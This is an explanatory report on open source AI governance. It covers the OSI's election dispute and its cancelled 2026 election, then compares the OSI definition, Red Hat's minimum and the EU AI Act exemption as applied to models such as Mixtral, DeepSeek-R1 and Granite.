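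Boards commonly expect some restraint from their members, and the OSI was entitled to treat an agreement with a clause crossed out as a different agreement. The timing is much harder to defend. If Kühn's account of the orientation meetings is right, the OSI changed a condition of eligibility after people had voted. Because the vote was advisory, the board could instead have counted every ballot, published the result and then declined to appoint anyone who would not sign, so that members at least knew whom they had chosen. IanKelling (2025), who helped write the Free Software Foundation's board agreement and voted for Fontana, says in a reader's comment, *Really horrible from OSI*, that the foundation does not ask new directors to sign before they join.

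The OSI partly conceded the point about timing. In April 2025 its board wrote that it should have checked whether candidates were eligible before voting began, and that it would ask future candidates to sign an agreement when nominated. It did not offer to change the clause. The board also acknowledged that both the election and the drafting of the AI definition had shown supporters wanted better ways to give it feedback.

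### No election in 2026, and no new definition yet

The OSI never used the new nomination rule, because its board voted in January 2026 not to hold that spring's election, with one director, Josh Berkus, opposed. The Open Source Initiative's *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026) said that public elections had caused confusion and reduced trust, and described them as "performatively democratic while being gameable and representative of only a small group". Kühn had made a similar criticism in March 2025, when he called the advisory vote an illusion of power and wrote that he would support the OSI if it openly let its directors choose their successors. The OSI thus adopted one of his two proposed remedies, though he had first asked for a fair election.

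The board set up a governance working group to recommend by September 2026 a better way of choosing directors. The Open Source Initiative's *2026-02-20 Board Meeting* (2026) names Suehle as its chair, with Piana and Hinds among the other five members. Three of the six had either won seats in the disputed election or helped to run the organisation that held it. That gave critics of the election little reason to expect an independent review, though it doesn't disqualify the three from serving.

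In August the group surveyed the public on how the OSI should select its directors. The OSI announced an update from the group on 2 December, in *Evolving How OSI Is Supervised* (2026). By then the OSI also had a new executive director, Duane O'Brien, who had opened its track at the All Things Open conference in Raleigh that autumn with a talk on the state of the organisation.

The definition has changed more slowly than the OSI planned. After releasing version 1.0, the OSI said its AI committee would suggest revisions every quarter. According to Joomla Community Magazine's summary, the OSI's roadmap was to collect problems during 2025, work through the major ones in 2026 and update the definition by the last quarter of that year. In October 2025 the OSI was preparing recommendations to its board on steps towards an updated version, according to the session description in All Things Open's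 *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025).

A year later, on 21 October 2026, the OSI held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future, also in Raleigh. *Open Source AI Salon* (2026), the OSI's invitation, announced working sessions with people from universities, industry, government and civil society on the definition's impact and practical use. In early December, less than a month before the roadmap's date, the OSI's website still listed version 1.0.

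## The two standards applied to actual models

Five models passed the Open Source Initiative's 2024 volunteer review of 13 systems: EleutherAI's Pythia, AI2's OLMo, LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder, and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would have passed under different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components.

These verdicts are rough. Most of the volunteers couldn't find the documents they needed, and the OSI published no verdict on three systems (Arctic, OpenCV and Viking). The reviewers worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, not the final text. LLM360 certified its own models, and three of Pythia's four reviewers came from EleutherAI. But Llama 2 failed even though two of its four reviewers worked for Meta.

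The Open Source Initiative warns in its FAQ that the results "are not certifications of any kind". It will keep approving legal documents but will not review individual systems, so nobody keeps an official list of open source AI. In *AI Openness* (2026), the industry body OpenUK still counted only the original five models as having passed.

Red Hat has not published a comparable list. The last column below applies Chris Wright's wording and assumes that "open source software components" means the software that runs or fine-tunes a finished model. Anyone can download the weights of every model in the table.

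| Model | Licence for the weights | Training code | Data information | OSI definition | Red Hat's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, OLMo, T5 | Apache 2.0 | Published | Detailed | Passed the 2024 review | Meets it |
| Amber, CrystalCoder | Apache 2.0 | Published | Detailed | Passed, self-certified | Meets it |
| BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon | Terms the OSI found too restrictive | No objection in the review | No objection in the review | Failed on licence | Falls short |
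| Llama 2 | Meta's community licence | Withheld | Very little | Failed | Falls short |
| Grok-1 | Apache 2.0 | Withheld | Very little | Failed | Meets it |
| Phi-2 | MIT | Withheld | Outline only | Failed | Meets it |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Apache 2.0 | Withheld | A phrase | Failed | Meets it |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Withheld | Partial | Fails | Meets it |
| Granite | Apache 2.0 | Some tools | Partial | No verdict | Meets it |

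Neither Red Hat nor the OSI would call Llama open source. Meta's licence for Llama 2 requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence, and it bans using the model's output to improve other language models. OpenUK helped Meta launch Llama 2 and still thinks Meta could not legitimately call it open source. The other three models that failed the OSI's review for missing components all meet Red Hat's minimum.

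### Mixtral

Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, shows the difference between the two standards most clearly. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) confirm that the base model and the version fine-tuned to follow instructions both carry the Apache 2.0 licence. The team also contributed changes to vLLM, an open source program for running models, so that people could run Mixtral entirely on open source software, and the model therefore meets both parts of Red Hat's minimum.

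The paper explains the design well. Each layer contains eight small networks, called experts, and a router picks two of them for each piece of text, so the model uses only 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters at a time. The paper says little about the training data except that it was multilingual, with a larger share of non-English languages than Mistral's previous model had. The launch post, Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023), adds that the data came from "the open Web". Nobody could build a substantially equivalent system from these descriptions, and Mistral did not release the training code either.

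Mistral did much the same two years later with the far larger Mistral Large 3, released under the Apache 2.0 licence. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information on the model's pretraining data. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the index, accused Mistral of "open-washing" for treating open weights and open source as the same thing. By Red Hat's minimum, Mistral would be entitled to call the model open source. TestingCatalog's *Mistral AI released Mistral 3 Large and Ministral 3 under Apache 2.0* names Red Hat among the firms that help Mistral optimise its models.

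A model that meets the OSI definition will nearly always meet Red Hat's minimum, because the OSI also requires free terms for the weights and approved licences for the code. A minor exception is that the OSI would accept weights that are "free by their nature", with no licence, whereas Wright asks for an open source licence. A model can meet Red Hat's minimum without meeting the OSI definition, because a developer can license weights without explaining where they came from. In the OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), five of the ten most used open models had OSI-approved licences, but the OSI pointed out that this did not mean they met its AI definition.

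BLOOM's developers documented its training data in detail, but the model falls short of Red Hat's minimum because its licence bans a list of harmful uses. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades 14 aspects of each model separately, ranked BLOOM near the top of 123 models in July 2026 and Mistral's well below. Yet Mixtral, released under Apache 2.0, meets Red Hat's minimum. That minimum makes sense for a company whose customers mainly want to know whether they may use a model, since Apache 2.0 gives their lawyers no list of forbidden uses to check. A researcher studying how training data shapes a model would be better off with BLOOM.

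### DeepSeek-R1 and Wright's complaint

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step. Its announcement, *DeepSeek-R1 Release*, called the model "fully open-source" and put the code and weights under the MIT licence, which is as permissive as Apache 2.0. The licence also lets people train other models on R1's output.

DeepSeek built R1 from an earlier model, V3-Base, which had a separate and more restrictive licence. DeepSeek owned both models, so it could change the terms. But it made two of the six smaller models released alongside R1 by fine-tuning Meta's Llama, and Meta's licence still applies to those two. They therefore fall short of Red Hat's minimum, even though DeepSeek advertised the release as MIT-licensed. Red Hat's Steve Watt had warned about this kind of relicensing problem.

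Wright criticised R1's licence for leaving the model's origins unclear, but no ordinary open source licence explains how a developer produced a model. The MIT licence grants permissions and disclaims liability, and its text would be the same for a fully documented model.

DeepSeek has since disclosed more. An expanded version of the R1 paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1*, which must postdate Wright's post because it tests a rival model released later that February, describes two bodies of data:

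- **The base model's data** came to 14.8 trillion tokens (short units of text) from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. Some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include such text deliberately.
- **The data for the reasoning training** included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The paper explains how DeepSeek scored the answers.

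The expanded version of the paper does describe the training data, although the European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry, last updated in December 2025, says the paper contains nothing on it. The description of the reasoning data comes fairly close to the detail the OSI wants. The description of the base model's data does not, because DeepSeek names no websites and does not explain where it got the e-books. DeepSeek also promises to release the fine-tuning and reasoning data publicly, but the paper has "xxx" where the address should be.

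The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, concluded that R1 was not open source and reported that an analyst for the OSI agreed. It also noted that outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had used data from its competitors, which OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly investigating. DeepSeek's later explanation may be true, but readers cannot check it. The OSI definition requires a list of the web sources and the filtering code, which readers could use to look for OpenAI's text themselves.

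R1 was still very useful to people who had only the weights and the paper. OpenUK says the documentation enabled Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, to start its own version within days. That project set out to reproduce the reasoning training but not the base model.

### Granite and InstructLab

Wright's example of open source AI was IBM's Granite 3.0 family. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) lists a Granite 3.0 model, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 under Apache 2.0, and Llama 4 Maverick under a community licence from Meta. IBM released Granite 4.0 under Apache 2.0 in October 2025, so the newer family also meets Red Hat's minimum.

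The OSI's data requirements are harder for Granite to meet. IBM describes the pretraining data as a mix of open source and proprietary data in its model cards for Granite 4.0, the short descriptions published with the weights. To satisfy all three parts of the OSI's data rule, IBM would also have to explain how it obtained and filtered the proprietary data, and list the public and third-party datasets that others could get.

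The model cards alone do not give the full description that the OSI wants, but IBM is unusually open about its models in other documents. In Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index for December 2025, which OpenUK summarises, IBM scored 95 out of 100, compared with an average of 41 and a score of 32 for DeepSeek. IBM may therefore be close to giving that description. The score doesn't show that IBM meets the OSI's whole definition, because the index rates how much a company discloses, whereas the OSI also requires the complete training code under an approved licence. The 63-point gap between IBM and DeepSeek matters to anyone who cares about a model's origins, but Red Hat's minimum treats their models alike.

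Wright's post repeatedly calls the Granite models "open source-licensed", a description the OSI could accept without agreeing that Granite is open source AI.

Red Hat's main example of working on a model without its original data was InstructLab, which it launched with IBM in 2024. In Red Hat's post about that year's summit, Wright imagined contributors building a chatbot about fishing. They would have gone about it like this:

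1. A contributor writes a short file of sample questions and answers about fishing, attaches a source document if the model needs new facts, and files it in a tree of topics.
2. A second model, called the teacher, uses the samples to generate a much larger set of questions and answers.
3. Software filters out the poor ones.
4. The contributor fine-tunes a Granite model on the rest and tests whether it has improved.
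5. The contributor can submit the original file to the project, whose maintainers review it for inclusion in a shared model.

Nobody needs IBM's pretraining data for any of this, which supports Wright's claim about how people improve models. The licences are essential, however. Red Hat's commercial version used Mixtral as the teacher. It could not have used Llama 2, whose licence forbade using its output to improve a rival model. But mistakes are even harder to trace than in the heating firm's assistant, because a second model is involved. If the fishing chatbot gives the wrong closed season for salmon, the error could come from the contributor's file, Granite's pretraining data or Mixtral's, and the contributor can check only the first.

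### The models Red Hat distributes

Red Hat does not restrict its catalogue to models that meet its minimum. In May 2025 it began offering third-party models on Hugging Face that it had tested on its platform. They included Llama models under Meta's licence and Apache-licensed models from Mistral and Alibaba. Red Hat calls these models "validated", meaning that they run well on its software, whatever their licence.

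This is consistent with Red Hat's position, as the company never promised to distribute only open source models. Wright's post had already mentioned helping customers with models "including open source-licensed models", which implies that there would be others. But a customer can't infer a model's licence from its presence in the catalogue, so the firm from the earlier example, which wanted to sell its heating assistant to other companies, would still have to read the terms for each model.

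### What the label is worth under EU law

The EU AI Act gives the open source label legal consequences. Providers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models, and providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Act exempts providers from these requirements if they release a model under a free and open source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

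The European Commission explained the conditions in guidelines published in July 2025. A licence that limits use to research, bans commercial use or imposes extra terms on companies with many users does not qualify, which rules out Llama's. The provider also can't charge for access to the model. The guidelines allow narrow, proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, which makes them more lenient than either Red Hat or the OSI.

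| | Red Hat's minimum | EU exemption | OSI definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to use, modify and share the weights | Required | Required | Required, as approved terms |
| Information about the architecture | Not mentioned | Required | Required, as code |
| Training code | Probably not required | Not required | Required |
| Account of the training data | Not required | Public summary, which non-exempt providers also owe | Detailed description and listings |
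| Most powerful models | Can qualify | Excluded if they pose systemic risk | Can qualify |

The exemption is much closer to Red Hat's position on the main point of dispute. A provider doesn't need to release training code or an OSI-style account of the data to qualify. It still has to publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy, like every other provider of general-purpose models.

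A new model released on R1's terms would probably qualify. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek's base model, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The reasoning training adds to this but is unlikely to triple it.

The EU uses its own test to decide who gets the AI Act's open source exemption, so a developer can qualify while failing the OSI definition. Lawmakers adopted the Act before the OSI finished version 1.0 of its definition. Carlo Piana had argued that the Act made an OSI definition urgent, and the definition could still influence how regulators read the law.

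### Whether a developer can take the weights back

Anastasia Stasenko, who runs the AI company Pleias, raised a different objection to licensed weights in an essay that OpenUK published in July 2026. Stasenko argues that if the data, methods and training code stay closed, the public has only something "a corporation can withdraw tomorrow", and that a community built on "a revocable gift" is a tenancy rather than a commons. The essay applies this argument to Llama, Granite, Mistral's models, Qwen and OLMo. Pleias trains its own models on openly licensed data, so it would benefit if buyers accepted the argument. Red Hat is one of OpenUK's sponsors.

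This is wrong as a description of most of those models' licences. Apache 2.0 grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence. Mistral stopped supporting Mixtral in March 2025, but its documentation page, *Mixtral 8x7B*, still links to the weights under Apache 2.0. If Mistral removed the files, anyone with a copy could still use, modify and share it. The objection is especially weak against OLMo, because AI2 also publishes the training data and code.

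However, the licence covers only what the developer has already released. Alibaba offered its Qwen 3.7 generation only through a paid service, while Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 remained available for download. People who had built on the older models could keep them but had no right to the next one. Without the data and the training code, they could not easily make an equivalent successor. They could fine-tune the old weights to add recent facts, but a model from 2026 would probably fall further behind over the years.

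An irrevocable licence also can't grant rights that the developer never had. If a court found that a model's weights unlawfully reproduced a publisher's books, the Apache licence would not protect the model's users. Better data information would let users judge that risk before they built a product on the model, though the risk would remain.

Stasenko proposes a GPL-style licence for weights, under which derivatives would have to stay open and commercial services would pay back a share of their revenue. The first condition would stop companies from closing off improved versions, which Apache 2.0 permits. The second would conflict with the Open Source Definition, which does not allow royalties. If copyright does not cover weights, which is legally unsettled, a developer may have no right on which to base either condition. The licence also would not oblige Alibaba to release its next model,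 or the data and code that others would need to train one.
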